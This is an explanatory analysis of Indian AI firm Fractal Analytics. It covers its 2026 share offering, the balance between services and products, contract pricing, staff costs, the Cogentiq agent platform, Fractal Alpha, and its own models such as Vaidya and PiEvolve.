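# Fractal Analytics: its business model and the label "pure-play AI company"

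## The company and its February 2026 share offering

Fractal Analytics is an Indian company that analyses data and builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for very large businesses. Its registered office is in Mumbai, but most of its revenue comes from abroad. In the year to March 2025, 65% came from the United States and 8% from India. Its clients are mainly consumer-goods makers, retailers, banks, insurers, and technology, telecoms and healthcare companies. Its shares began trading on India's two main stock exchanges, BSE and NSE, on 16 February 2026. Business Today (2026) described Fractal as India's first "pure-play" enterprise AI company, which roughly means one with no other line of business. White & Case, a law firm that advised on the offering, called it a milestone for India's AI sector.

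According to its 2023–24 annual report, Fractal Analytics' first client was an Indian financial institution, for which it built predictive models for approving loans within 30 minutes. Such a model uses records of past loans, including borrowers' incomes and whether they repaid, to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. The lender can then approve the safest applications at once and send the doubtful ones to an employee. This makes decisions faster and, if the model is good, better. Fractal now does similar work across many business functions and also sells software. It had 5,722 employees in September 2025.

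Fractal's accounts are in rupees. Its offer documents give amounts in millions, while Indian newspapers use the crore, which is ten million. The company's financial year ends on 31 March and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so FY25 ran from April 2024 to March 2025. In FY25, the last full year before the offering, Fractal had revenue of ₹27,654 million and a profit of ₹2,206 million. Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026) put revenue for July to September 2026, the second quarter of FY27 (Q2 FY27), at ₹956.5 crore (₹9,565 million). That was 20% more than a year earlier, and net profit more than doubled to ₹79.2 crore (₹792 million).

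### From Fractal Communications to Fractal Analytics

The registrar of companies in Mumbai incorporated the business on 28 March 2000 as Fractal Communications Limited. Seven people signed its founding memorandum, including Srikanth Velamakanni and Pranay Agrawal, the founders who were still with the company when it listed. The company changed its name to Fractal Technologies on 28 March 2001, to match its business by its own account, and to Fractal Analytics on 7 May 2004. Its legal name has never included "artificial intelligence", although it now calls its main division Fractal.ai.

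Fractal's early clients were lenders and consumer-goods companies. Before 2010 it opened an office in New Jersey to reach large American companies and wrote some software of its own, including Pincer, for setting prices, and Eavesdrop, for gauging sentiment. In FY17 it bought 4i, which strengthened its consulting for consumer-goods companies, and in FY18 it bought Final Mile, a specialist in behavioural science. Between 2020 and 2022 it bought all of Neal Analytics, Asper.ai and Senseforth.ai, and a majority of Analytics Vidhya, an education platform.

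Outside investors paid for part of this growth. After an earlier round from TA FVCI Investors, Fractal raised $200 million in FY19 from Quinag Bidco, a vehicle of the private-equity firm Apax Partners. Another private-equity firm, TPG, invested a further $360 million through its vehicle TPG Fett Holdings. Private-equity firms invest pooled money for a limited number of years and then need to sell, and a stock-exchange listing is one common way to do so. By February 2026 TPG held 25.5% of Fractal and Apax 18.6%, counting shares that staff could get by exercising vested options. Rohan Haldea, an Apax partner, chaired the board.

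Indian securities law also requires a company to name its "promoters", the people who founded it or control it. Fractal named five: Velamakanni, Agrawal, Chetana Kumar, Narendra Kumar Agrawal and Rupa Krishnan Agrawal. Together they held just under 18% on the same measure, less than TPG held.

### The offer documents

Fractal filed a draft prospectus for its public share offering with the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), on 12 August 2025. Indian Startup News (2025) described this as the company's second attempt to go public. Both stock exchanges approved the plan in principle on 14 October.

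On 2 February 2026 Fractal filed a near-final prospectus, known in India as a red herring prospectus, which omits only the details that depend on the price. Fractal Analytics' *Abridged Prospectus* (2026), the summary that accompanied the application form, has a bracketed dot wherever the number of shares should be. The final prospectus followed on 11 February, the day bidding closed.

Press articles about Fractal from 2025 give figures from the August draft, several of which changed in the February document. In its *Price Band Advertisement* (2026), which announced a price range of ₹857 to ₹900 a share, Fractal Analytics told investors to rely only on the red herring prospectus.

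### What was sold, and by whom

Fractal Analytics (2026) gave the final terms in the allotment notice it issued on 13 February. Investors bought 31,523,948 shares for a total of ₹28,339 million. They paid ₹900 per share, the top of the range, except for employees, who paid ₹85 less. *Latham Advises Fractal Analytics on US$314 Million IPO* (2026), from the company's legal adviser, Latham & Watkins, gives the dollar value.

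About 64% of the money raised in Fractal's public offering went to existing shareholders. The company issued 11,408,394 new shares and received ₹10,235 million for them, before expenses. Existing shareholders sold another 20,115,554 shares for ₹18,104 million in what Indian rules call an offer for sale, though none of the five promoters sold any.

The February offering was much smaller than the one planned in August. The August draft proposed selling ₹12,793 million of new shares and ₹36,207 million of existing ones, for a total of ₹49,000 million. The table compares the sellers' original plans, as listed in The Week's *AI solutions provider Fractal Analytics files draft papers* (2025), with what they sold in February, and shows what they had paid for their shares.

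| Seller | Planned in August 2025 (₹ million) | Sold in February 2026 (₹ million) | Shares sold | Average cost per share (₹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPG Fett Holdings (TPG) | 19,996 | 4,500 | 5,000,000 | 642 |
| Quinag Bidco (Apax) | 14,626 | 8,809 | 9,787,777 | 173 |
| GLM Family Trust | 1,290 | 4,500 | 5,000,000 | none (a gift) |
| Satya Kumari Remala and Rao Venkateswara Remala | 295 | 295 | 327,777 | 2 |

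The average costs are adjusted for the bonus shares Fractal issued in July 2025, when every shareholder received four free shares for each one held. A share bought for ₹1,000 before then counts as five shares at ₹200. The averages leave out shares that a holder had sold or transferred earlier. GLM Family Trust received its original shares as a gift, so it has no purchase price.

With those allowances made, the two private-equity firms had very different gains. Apax sold at a little over five times its average cost, and TPG at 1.4 times. Apax sold about 31% of its shares and TPG under 12%. TPG had also cut its planned sale by far the most, from almost ₹20,000 million to ₹4,500 million. TPG may simply have been waiting for a better price because its gain was modest, though a fund's own timetable can matter as much as the price.

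SEBI's limits on changes to a draft offer probably explain the total size of the cut. Under *Nature of changes in the offer document* (2018), a schedule to SEBI's rules on share issues, a company must file a fresh draft if the value of its new shares changes by more than 20%, or that of the offer for sale by more than 50%. Both cuts stopped less than ₹1 million short of these limits. Fractal reduced the new shares by ₹2,558 million, against a limit of ₹2,558.6 million, and the sellers reduced their part by ₹18,103 million, against a limit of ₹18,103.5 million.

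With the first cut, Fractal reduced the amount it would raise from new shares by ₹2,558 million. The draft had allowed for a private sale of new shares before the public offering, worth up to the same amount (₹255.8 crore) according to Outlook Business' *Fractal Files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO*. A company that sells shares privately in this way normally takes them off the public issue, but Fractal stated in its price advertisement that no such sale had taken place.

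The 50% limit also helps explain the unusual figure in the table for GLM Family Trust, which sold three and a half times what it had first planned. The limit applies to the sellers as a group. If the trust had kept to its original ₹1,290 million while TPG and Apax cut back as they did, the offer for sale would have been ₹14,894 million, well under half of the August figure, and Fractal would have had to file a new draft. The final size was the smallest possible without a new draft, so it is a poor guide to how much the investors wanted to sell in February, which may have been less.

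### Who bought

SEBI's rules required Fractal to reserve at least 75% of the offer, excluding the employees' portion, for institutional buyers such as mutual funds and insurers, because the company had not met the regulator's standard test of past operating profits (it made losses before exceptional items and tax in both FY23 and FY24). Individuals applying for small amounts could receive at most 10%.

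Before general bidding opened on 9 February, 41 "anchor" investors, institutions that commit early, had taken 13,869,499 shares, or 44% of the offering. Fractal then received bids for 2.8 times the remaining shares. Institutions accounted for nearly all of the surplus, bidding for 4.38 times their allotted portion, while small investors bid for 1.09 times theirs. Employees applied for only 65% of the shares set aside for them, despite the discount.

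### What Fractal planned to do with the new money

In the red herring prospectus Fractal committed the ₹10,235 million, less its share of the expenses, to these uses:

- ₹3,551 million for research and development and for sales and marketing in Fractal Alpha, its small second division, which consists of separately managed AI businesses. Fractal planned to spend ₹1,545 million of this in FY27 and ₹2,006 million in FY28.
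- ₹2,649 million to repay borrowings of its American subsidiary, Fractal USA, almost all of it in FY27.
- ₹1,211 million for new offices in India, spread over FY27 and FY28.
- ₹571 million for laptops, over the same two years.
- The remainder for acquisitions that it had not yet identified, "other strategic initiatives" and general corporate purposes.

The four specified items total ₹7,982 million, which leaves at most ₹2,253 million for the last. Fractal appointed CARE Ratings, an Indian credit-rating agency, to monitor how it spends the money.

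## Services: how Fractal sells skilled work

The offices and laptops on Fractal's spending list are for the staff who bring in most of its revenue. Services revenue comes from work that staff do for a particular client, while product revenue comes from subscriptions and licences for software that Fractal can also sell to others. Products, including the agent platform Cogentiq, brought in only 4% of revenue in Q2 FY27, according to Business Standard. Nearly all the rest came from services.

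A service can still involve a great deal of software. For PepsiCo, Fractal has worked on an AI system that adjusts a packaging line with more than 300 settings, too many for a human operator to tune well. On its March 2026 earnings call, Fractal (2026) reported higher output and less waste from the project. Another manufacturer would have different machines and data, so a team would probably have to redo much of the work.

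The source of Fractal's revenue matters because it affects how many people the company needs in order to grow. Suppose ten engineers can serve one client for a year. Serving two clients in the same way takes about twenty, so Fractal's costs double along with its revenue. A second subscription to finished software costs far less to supply. The software may be expensive to write and may never find enough buyers, but if it does, revenue can grow much faster than staff.

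The two kinds of revenue overlap. Service teams reuse code from earlier projects, and engineers often have to adapt products to a client's data. On its July 2026 earnings call, Fractal (2026) told analysts that Cogentiq revenue might include both licence fees and payment for these engineers, and that it was still working out how to report them. Two months earlier, in Fractal's *Q4 and FY2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Velamakanni, the group chief executive, argued that building every project on Cogentiq turns a service business into "something closer to a software business". If he is right, revenue should grow faster than headcount, which outsiders can check.

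### From choosing a problem to a system in use

In its August 2025 draft prospectus, part of which India Infoline republished, Fractal described how it builds a relationship with a new client. A team that specialises in winning clients and a team that manages Fractal's partnerships with other companies help the client choose a first problem. Once the relationship has matured, a team that knows the client's industry takes over. It looks for more problems in the same department, extends successful systems to new locations and approaches other departments.

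First projects tend to be small. A Morgan Stanley analyst suggested on Fractal's July call that this makes revenue uneven from quarter to quarter. Velamakanni replied that projects were getting larger, though he did not expect this to affect the company's results for some time.

Fractal's *Performance Update* (2026), an investor presentation from July, describes an example project for one of the 50 largest companies in the United States. The client sells fuel at hundreds of filling stations and promises customers the lowest price, so it has to react when a competitor cuts prices.

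The retailer was slow to update its prices. A vendor supplied competitors' prices every three to four hours. Employees then copied them into large spreadsheets, added internal data and applied pricing rules by hand, which took another hour or two. Finally, a buyer, the employee responsible for the price, approved or changed it. The cycle took five to eight hours, and a price that was out of line could go unnoticed for more than 48 hours.

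The system Fractal built collects competitors' prices and the retailer's own data every 15 minutes. It then recommends prices using fixed rules and a machine-learning model that finds patterns in past data. Another layer of AI explains each recommendation, and the buyer still approves, rejects or overrides it. The system flags anomalies within 15 to 30 minutes of a price change. According to Fractal, the retailer now uses the system in all its warehouses and plans to introduce it worldwide.

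Getting employees to trust such a system is part of the work. Velamakanni said on Fractal's March call that the company records when people override a recommendation and whether the override helped. Over time, he said, people find that some of their overrides make the result worse, and they start to rely on the system more.

Fractal did not disclose the terms of the contract. It also did not name the fuel retailer, so outsiders cannot easily check the improvement. But it is fairly clear that the labour goes into finding the data, connecting the client's systems, turning its pricing policy into rules and persuading the buyers to use the result.

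### Four kinds of contract

Fractal listed four kinds of contract in its draft prospectus under which a client could pay for a system like this. The table gives the terms of each and when Fractal "books" the revenue, or records it in its accounts, which can be before or after the client pays. The last column is an inference from the terms and assumes that the two sides do not renegotiate the price midway.

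| Contract | What the client pays for | When Fractal books the revenue | Who gains if the work takes fewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and material | Staff time, at hourly, daily or monthly rates | As staff do the work | The client, because its bill falls |
| Fixed price | A scope of work, at a price set on signing | Evenly over time for a retainer; otherwise in line with costs | Fractal |
| Output-based | Agreed outputs | On reaching each milestone or delivering the final output | Fractal |
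| Subscription or licence | Use of software | Starting some time after signing | Fractal, because the fee does not depend on hours |

Under a retainer, the client pays for a team's continuing help over a set period. For other fixed-price work, Fractal estimates its progress by the share of the expected cost it has incurred. If a project has a price of ₹100 million and an expected cost of ₹60 million, and Fractal has spent ₹15 million by the end of the quarter, it counts the project as a quarter complete and books ₹25 million in revenue. This method depends on a good cost estimate. If the expected cost were ₹75 million, the same spending would make the project only a fifth complete, and Fractal would book ₹20 million.

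Under any of the three service contracts, Fractal records little revenue until its staff can start work. In the last quarter of FY26, a data delay kept it from starting some work for one of the largest American technology companies. Velamakanni told analysts on the company's May call that this had reduced revenue from that client.

An invented example shows the effect of a shorter job. Suppose Fractal expects a project to take 1,000 hours, with each hour costing it ₹3,000 in pay. It can charge either ₹5,500 an hour or a fixed ₹5.5 million. These figures leave Fractal with 45% of the price after staff costs, close to its real gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work). Amounts in the table are in millions of rupees.

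| Hours worked | Staff cost | Client pays by the hour | Fractal keeps | Client pays a fixed price | Fractal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2.10 | 3.85 | 1.75 | 5.50 | 3.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| 1,300 | 3.90 | 7.15 | 3.25 | 5.50 | 1.60 |

If better tools cut the job to 700 hours, Fractal keeps ₹0.9 million more than expected under the fixed price, but ₹0.75 million less if it charges by the hour. An overrun has the opposite effect, which is why Fractal assesses the risks of each fixed-price job before agreeing to it.

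The example also assumes that Fractal finds other paid work to fill the 300 hours its employees save. It has to pay their salaries in any case. Fractal (2026) warned investors in its February 2026 allotment notice that its profits would suffer if it did not make adequate use of its staff.

Fractal wants more of its work to be output-based. Ashwath Bhat, then its chief financial officer, said on Fractal's March call that the company manages the whole job on such projects and can use its own productivity tools to raise the margin. In May, Velamakanni said the gross margin on output-based and outcome-based work was five to seven percentage points higher than on work priced by input, such as staff time.

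If Fractal charged the same price under both kinds of contract, that gap would mean direct costs were only about a tenth lower. The gap may be this modest because clients take much of the benefit through lower prices. Velamakanni said in May that some clients wanted to use AI to modernise their technology for 50% to 75% less than other suppliers would charge. A fixed price also protects Fractal only until the client negotiates the next contract. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) described pricing pressure across India's IT services sector, so Fractal's clients may well have alternatives.

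### How much revenue comes from each

On its earnings calls, Fractal divides its revenue broadly between payment for inputs and payment for outputs, outcomes or licences. There it has not broken the revenue down by the four kinds of contract. An output is something Fractal delivers, while an outcome is a result for the client's business. A lender buying a system to help it assess loans could pay for the engineers' time (an input), a working system (an output) or an increase in the number of loans it can process (an outcome). If the lender pays for the outcome, Fractal bears some of the risk that the lender's employees will not use the system.

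In July 2026 Velamakanni said that 58% of revenue came from work priced by input and 42% from outputs, outcomes and licences. Licences were 3% of revenue, which leaves about 39% for outputs and outcomes. Most of that must be output-based, since Bhat had called outcome-based work "quite limited" in March. It is less clear whether fixed-price contracts count as input or output pricing. A contract for a finished system is much like an output-based one, whereas a retainer is closer to paying for time.

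The 42% was up from about 40% in May, when Velamakanni set a target of 60% within two to three years. In July he spoke of reaching it "over the next few quarters". If the share kept rising by two points a quarter, it would reach 60% in a little over two years, which fits the earlier target better. Even at 60%, most of the revenue would probably still pay for the work of Fractal's employees, because charging for outputs may reduce the hours each project takes, but new projects would still need people.

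### What the staff cost

Most of Fractal's revenue goes to its employees. In FY23 it spent ₹16,085 million, or 81.0% of revenue, on what Indian accounts call employee benefits, mainly salaries and bonuses. The share fell to 79.1% in FY24 and 72.5% in FY25, when the cost was ₹20,048 million. These figures cover the whole workforce, including sales, research and administration.

Stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a set price, are a separate cost that fell from 8.0% of revenue in FY23 to 2.9% in FY25. With options included, staff costs fell from 89.0% of revenue to 75.4%. Fractal relies little on outsourced workers. It had 154 in March 2025, and they cost 2.1% of that year's revenue.

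Fractal did not achieve this by spending less on pay. Its employee benefits bill rose by 25% between FY23 and FY25, in line with headcount, while revenue rose by 39%. The cost per employee, based on year-end headcount, was ₹3.81 million in FY23 and ₹3.82 million in FY25.

It is a little surprising that this average barely moved, because wages were rising. In the draft prospectus Fractal listed several ways in which it had offset wage inflation:

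- choosing the mix of expertise and location for each project
- raising prices in line with the cost of living
- keeping more of its staff busy on paid work
- recruiting from more varied sources and training people itself
- making better use of technology in its own processes

A flat average cost would fit a shift towards junior staff or cheaper locations, though it does not prove one.

Voluntary departures from Fractal also fell, from 23.7% of staff in FY23 to 16.3% in FY25. Departures are a problem for a services company because the person leaving may be one of the few who understand a particular client's data.

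Employee benefits were 72.2% of revenue in the half-year to September 2025, down from 74.7% in the same half of the previous year. The share was barely below the figure for the whole of FY25, but it tends to be higher in the first half, after the annual pay rise.

### Has revenue grown faster than staff?

If Fractal were becoming something like a software company, its revenue should grow faster than its workforce for years at a time. The table compares the two, with growth measured from a year earlier.

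| Period | Revenue (₹ million) | Revenue growth | Employees at end of period | Headcount growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY24 | 21,963 | 10.6% | 4,639 | 9.9% |
| FY25 | 27,654 | 25.9% | 5,254 | 13.3% |
| April to September 2025 | 15,590 | 19.9% | 5,722 | 20.3% |
| FY26 | 32,997 | 19.3% | 5,868 | 11.7% |

Revenue grew almost twice as fast as headcount in FY25, but in the following half-year both grew by about 20%. The second comparison is slightly unfair to Fractal because it includes all 468 people added during those six months, and anyone who joined in September had little time to bring in revenue. The average of the headcounts at the start and end of each half-year grew by about 17%, a little more slowly than revenue.

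Fractal then added only 146 people in the second half of FY26, ending the year with 5,868, according to NiftyTrader's *Fractal Analytics Q4 Results*. That total is consistent with the "5,800+" in Fractal's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Over the full year, revenue grew 19% and headcount grew 12%, so revenue again grew faster.

Most of that difference came from the exchange rate. Clients pay Fractal mainly in dollars, and a weaker rupee makes each dollar worth more in its accounts. A $100,000 fee is ₹8.4 million at 84 rupees to the dollar and ₹8.8 million at 88, roughly the average rates in FY25 and FY26. Fractal's revenue grew by 14% in dollars in FY26, and by 13% with all exchange-rate changes removed. That is only slightly more than the growth in headcount.

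Fractal itself measures revenue per billable employee, meaning an employee whose work clients pay for. In FY26 this was ₹7.5 million ($85,000), up 5% in rupees. The rise in dollars must have been close to zero, since total revenue grew by 19% in rupees but 14% in dollars. For the year to June 2026, the figure was still ₹7.5 million, up 3% from a year earlier, but the dollar figure had slipped to $83,000.

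Revenue per employee is an imperfect measure of productivity. Fractal's fees depend partly on where its staff are, so moving work from the United States to India could reduce revenue per employee even if employees did as much work. The figure could also stay flat while each employee does more, if clients demand lower prices because AI makes the work quicker. The explanation makes little difference to investors, though, because either way Fractal's growth in FY26, apart from the currency effect, came mainly from having more employees.

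Fractal has kept hiring, and had 6,029 employees at the end of June 2026, 161 more than in March. Bhat told analysts in July that the company had added people to support future growth, so some of them may not have been bringing in much revenue yet. Revenue grew 20% in Q2 FY27, but only 10% without the currency effect. At that rate, underlying revenue per employee rises only if headcount grows by less than 10%.

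## Products: Cogentiq, Fractal Alpha and Fractal's own models

Fractal's segment accounts do not show how much software it sells, because neither of its two segments separates products from services. Fractal.ai, the main segment, contains nearly all the services and also the products that run on Cogentiq. The businesses in Fractal Alpha, which Fractal started or bought, sell subscriptions and licences. In its abridged prospectus, Fractal reported FY25 revenue of ₹27,037 million for Fractal.ai and ₹644 million, or 2.3% of the total, for Fractal Alpha.

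### How Cogentiq works

Cogentiq is a platform for building and running AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in several steps and can operate other software. A company could build an agent itself with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. But according to Fractal's web page for Cogentiq, *Put AI agents to work across your business*, problems tend to start after a successful demonstration, when the agent cannot reach the systems it needs, the compliance department cannot check that it is safe, and the second agent costs as much to build as the first.

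Cogentiq has five layers that are meant to solve these problems. Suppose a lender wants help with assessing loans for apartment buildings:

1. **Context.** Staff record what the lender's terms mean and how they relate, for example that one borrower can have several loans. They also record the lender's rules and which tools the agents may use.
2. **Connect.** Connectors let agents read data in the lender's existing systems, so the lender need not move it first. The permissions in those systems still apply.
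3. **Build.** Employees who understand lending assemble agents on a visual canvas with little programming. Engineers can extend the same agents in code.
4. **Run.** Cogentiq coordinates the agents. One might collect documents while another compares the loan with the lender's guidelines and a third drafts a recommendation. The run can pause until a named person approves it, then continue from the same point.
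5. **Govern.** Cogentiq logs which agent acted, what data it used and what the run cost. It also applies the same access rules and quality tests to every agent.

Fractal has built a system of this kind for an American housing-finance institution. Employees there used to spend about a week gathering data from separate systems, checking a loan against the guidelines and writing a memo. The new system drafts the memo and cites a source for each point, but an employee still makes the decision. In its July 2026 presentation, Fractal reported that the system had cut preparation time by about half.

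Human approval matters because errors build up along a chain of agents. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, the chain is right about 77% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. An analyst from Kotak Securities raised this problem on the March 2026 earnings call. Velamakanni replied that Fractal designs its systems around human input and approvals, and that the systems need less of both as the models improve.

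Cogentiq's clients can choose OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Fractal's own Fathom, and can use different models for different steps. They normally pay the model provider directly. Fractal told analysts in March that it charges for Cogentiq by licence or by output, not by how much a client uses another company's model. This protects Fractal if agents need far more computing than expected, but Fractal also earns nothing extra when a client's usage rises, unless the contract allows for it.

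The current product page describes Cogentiq as a platform subscription that clients can buy from Fractal or through Amazon's online marketplace for business software. The fee depends on the scope and where the client runs the system.

### How much work a new client needs

Cogentiq will have the economics of software only if most of the work done for one client can be reused for the next. Fractal divides the context layer into knowledge about an industry, knowledge about one organisation and details of a single use. A second lender could start with the first lender's industry definitions, but someone would still have to connect its own policies and databases.

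When it launched the platform, Fractal promised business users "no code and no dependencies". Its current page for the platform lists several groups to involve, including data architects, data engineers, AI engineers and the client's security team. Fractal now estimates that putting a first agent into use takes six to eight weeks if the process is clearly defined and the client has named someone responsible for the data. That is quick for a large company.

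Fractal's narrower products need less customization for each client. Cogentiq E-Commerce helps brands that sell through online marketplaces shift stock and advertising money as demand changes. According to Fractal's launch announcement, a client can start using it two days after signing up and needs only a data connection to the marketplace. Fractal also sells a version for insurance underwriting and is building others for supply chains and customer service. These products probably have a better chance than the general platform of growing without extra staff, because each one solves the same problem for every buyer.

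### How large the products business is

In November 2026, Business Standard reported that Fractal's products had reached an annual run-rate of more than ₹150 crore (₹1,500 million), up 39% from a year earlier. A run-rate is the revenue a business would have in a year if it continued at its current pace. Products brought in 4% of the quarter's revenue, and four times that amount is a similar figure, ₹1,530 million.

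Business Standard did not specify whether this figure includes Fractal Alpha, but Fractal's July documents make it very likely that it does. On that month's earnings call, Fractal put licences at 3% of all revenue, or about ₹270 million for the quarter. Fractal Alpha alone had revenue of ₹240 million. If the November figure excluded Fractal Alpha, products and Fractal Alpha together would have made up more than 6% of revenue, only three months after Fractal put licences at 3%.

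The July presentation also supports this. It groups three businesses under "R&D backed products", and their figures match those of Cogentiq, Asper.ai and, presumably, Analytics Vidhya. The last two are the businesses in Fractal Alpha. Asper.ai had an annual run-rate of $9 million, and the third business had revenue of $4 million over the previous year. Together these come to about ₹1,220 million at the exchange rate of the time, which is most of the November total.

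Cogentiq and any other products in the main segment bring in little revenue. Subtracting those two businesses from ₹1,530 million leaves about ₹310 million a year. Subtracting four times Fractal Alpha's latest quarterly revenue leaves about ₹570 million. Either way, Cogentiq brings in roughly 1% of Fractal's revenue. This rough estimate may miss Cogentiq's contribution to contracts that Fractal counts as services, but the sales data from July suggest a business of similar size. Cogentiq then had just over ten clients and a $4 million "qualified pipeline" of possible sales that had passed a first check.

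Velamakanni said in November that Cogentiq beat all existing options, including systems that clients had built themselves, in many competitive situations. Sales do not yet reflect the advantage he claimed. He had told analysts in July that product deals are much smaller than service deals, which partly explains this.

Products are growing about twice as fast as the rest of the company, but from a very low base. If product revenue kept growing at 39% a year and total revenue at 20%, products would reach 10% of revenue in a little over six years. They are worth having before then because licences are so profitable. On the May 2026 call, Fractal (2026) said licences have a gross margin 25 to 30 percentage points higher than work priced by output or outcome. But at 4% of revenue, licences can add only about one point to the whole company's gross margin.

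### Fractal Alpha's two businesses

Asper.ai sells software that consumer-goods companies use to plan how to increase their revenue. It had 20 clients in July 2026, up from about 15 in May. Its run-rate had risen 59% in a year, but its revenue for April to June was flat. Bhat attributed the gap to the delay between signing a contract and booking revenue from it, so the run-rate includes some contracts that have not yet produced revenue. Bhat expected a much stronger second half of FY27.

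Analytics Vidhya runs an online community for data scientists and trains employees of large companies. It also holds an annual conference, which lifts its revenue in the July-to-September quarter. Fractal bought the remaining 44.08% of the business for ₹487 million, according to Trendlyne's *Fractal Analytics Ltd*, and has owned all of it since November 2025. That price values the whole business at about ₹1,100 million. Fractal's product revenue probably includes Analytics Vidhya, in which case some of that 4% comes from courses and events rather than software.

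Fractal Alpha has grown quickly and reduced its losses, as the table shows. The losses in the table are "adjusted", meaning they leave out stock-option costs and some other items. Before those adjustments, the segment lost ₹616 million in FY23, ₹494 million in FY24 and ₹283 million in FY25.

| Year | Revenue (₹ million) | Growth | Adjusted loss (₹ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY23 | 190 | n/a | 539 |
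| FY24 | 365 | 92% | 443 |
| FY25 | 644 | 76% | 257 |
| FY26 | 908 | 41% | 150 |

Most of the growth in FY26 came in the first half. Revenue rose 64% year on year from April to September 2025, but only about 24% from October to March. In March 2026 Bhat said that American tariffs had made Asper.ai's clients slower to sign new contracts. Growth slowed further to 20% in the first quarter of FY27.

Losses also rose sharply in that quarter, to ₹140 million, almost as much as in all of FY26. Bhat attributed this largely to a reorganisation in which Fractal moved its education-technology teams and Iqigai, a product that uses AI to assess job applicants, from Fractal.ai to Analytics Vidhya. A July filing by Fractal (2026) covered the sale of business units to Analytics Vidhya.

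The move cannot explain the whole increase, because the previous year's loss was only ₹42 million even after Fractal restated the figures as if the teams had already moved. Revenue and gross margin imply that the segment's other costs rose from about ₹187 million to about ₹296 million. Fractal seems to be spending much more on these businesses.

### The offer money assigned to Fractal Alpha

Fractal set aside ₹3,551 million from its February offering for further spending on Fractal Alpha. That is five and a half times the segment's revenue in FY25, almost four times its revenue in FY26, and more than two and a half times its combined adjusted losses over the past four years.

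Not all of the ₹3,551 million will appear as losses, because some of it will pay for work that Fractal Alpha would have done anyway, and Fractal can record part of its research spending as an asset. The sum is still a large bet on two small businesses, one of which earns much of its money from training. Fractal could have kept Fractal Alpha going for far less, so it must expect the segment to become several times larger.

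Fractal had probably spent little of this money by the end of June 2026. Its unspent offer proceeds fell by roughly ₹2,680 million, from about ₹9,570 million in March to ₹6,891 million in June. It had set aside ₹2,649 million to repay debt, and it repaid its long-term debt in April. That leaves about ₹30 million for everything else, although Fractal planned to spend ₹1,545 million on Fractal Alpha during FY27.

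If Fractal keeps to the plan, Fractal Alpha's losses could grow further before they shrink. PL's *Fractal Analytics* (2026), a broker's note from the day the shares listed, assumed that the segment would break even in FY27, which looks unlikely after the first quarter.

### The stake in Qure.ai

Qure.ai is a healthcare company that Fractal started and later spun out. Its AI helps doctors identify tuberculosis, lung cancer and stroke. Fractal owned 31.5% of it in March 2026, which is too little for Qure.ai to count as a subsidiary. Fractal therefore excludes Qure.ai's revenue from its reported revenue, including the product figures, but records a share of Qure.ai's losses.

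Much of Qure.ai's revenue came from tuberculosis programmes funded directly or indirectly by USAID, the US government's foreign-aid agency. When the government closed it in 2025, that money "dried up instantly", Velamakanni said in May 2026. He added that Qure.ai now had a very strong order book.

Qure.ai's revenue recovered in April to June 2026, rising 160% from a year earlier to ₹24 crore (₹240 million), but Fractal's share of its loss also rose slightly, from ₹22 crore to ₹23 crore. If that share matches Fractal's stake, Qure.ai lost around ₹73 crore in the quarter, three times its revenue. Velamakanni had predicted in May that Qure.ai would not add to Fractal's losses in the new financial year. The stake may still prove valuable, since a young medical company can lose money for years before it succeeds.

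### Research spending

Fractal spent ₹2,120 million on research and development in FY26, or 6.4% of revenue. That was 48% more than the year before, so FY25 spending was about ₹1,430 million, or 5.2% of revenue. In March 2026 Velamakanni spoke of "consistent investments of 6% to 8% of revenue", but the FY25 share was below that range.

In April to June 2026 the share rose again, to 6.7%. Fractal spent ₹610 million in those three months, more than twice its licence revenue. The money goes mainly to Cogentiq, Asper.ai and Analytics Vidhya. Some of it also supports the service business, so licence revenue alone is too strict a measure of whether the research pays.

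Velamakanni told analysts in July that Fractal would raise research spending to as much as 10% of revenue, but only by using part of any increase in its gross margin. He also said that research should turn into revenue faster, and that he had asked the research team to "work backwards from revenue", which is a reasonable request given that Fractal's products bring in 4% of its revenue.

### Fathom, Vaidya and PiEvolve

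Fractal has released Fathom-R1-14B, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before giving an answer. It has 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Fractal published it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Cogentiq's clients can use Fathom models, but they can just as easily choose a model from a larger developer.

Vaidya is Fractal's healthcare model, and a free health assistant of the same name runs on it. Fractal launched version 2.0 in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Tribune's *Newly Listed Fractal Crosses Rs 100 Cr PAT in Q3* reported that this version was the first model to score above 50 on HealthBench (Hard), ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

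OpenAI created HealthBench to test how well models respond in conversations about health. Doctors wrote the grading criteria, which might include whether an answer advises emergency care when a patient needs it. The hard version uses conversations that leading models handled badly. The score is roughly the share of available points that a model earns, so a score of 50 does not mean that Vaidya gets half of its diagnoses right.

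The result was impressive for a company of Fractal's size, but Vaidya may since have lost its lead. All three rivals in the comparison came out in 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. In May 2026 Velamakanni still described Vaidya as the first model to pass 50, but that would remain true even if later models scored higher. He had said in November that AI models were becoming more capable every week.

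Vaidya might start to earn money in two ways. Since the spring, outside developers have been able to build it into their own software, a service for which model companies usually charge. Fractal also signed an agreement in July to test it, under the name Cogentiq Health, in several of Mumbai's public hospitals, but announced no fee for the pilot. Mumbai's municipal corporation will look at staff training, doctors' experience and public feedback before deciding whether to use the system across the city, whose health facilities receive more than 16 million outpatient visits a year.

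A third project, PiEvolve, is a system of agents that builds and improves machine-learning models. In March, Fractal reported that PiEvolve was the first agent to score above 60% on MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering. Fractal's staff and clients can use it. A related product, Cogentiq Data Science, automates the same kind of work, from preparing data to making recommendations. Fractal gives the example of a private-equity firm that wants to estimate sales at a company it owns and understand why some locations do better than others.

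Fractal has not reported any revenue from Fathom or Vaidya, and its product revenue outside Fractal Alpha is small, which suggests that they bring in very little. But Velamakanni said in March that research shows clients what Fractal can do, which could win it service contracts. PiEvolve could also let employees finish projects faster, which would raise Fractal's margin on work that it does not bill by the hour.

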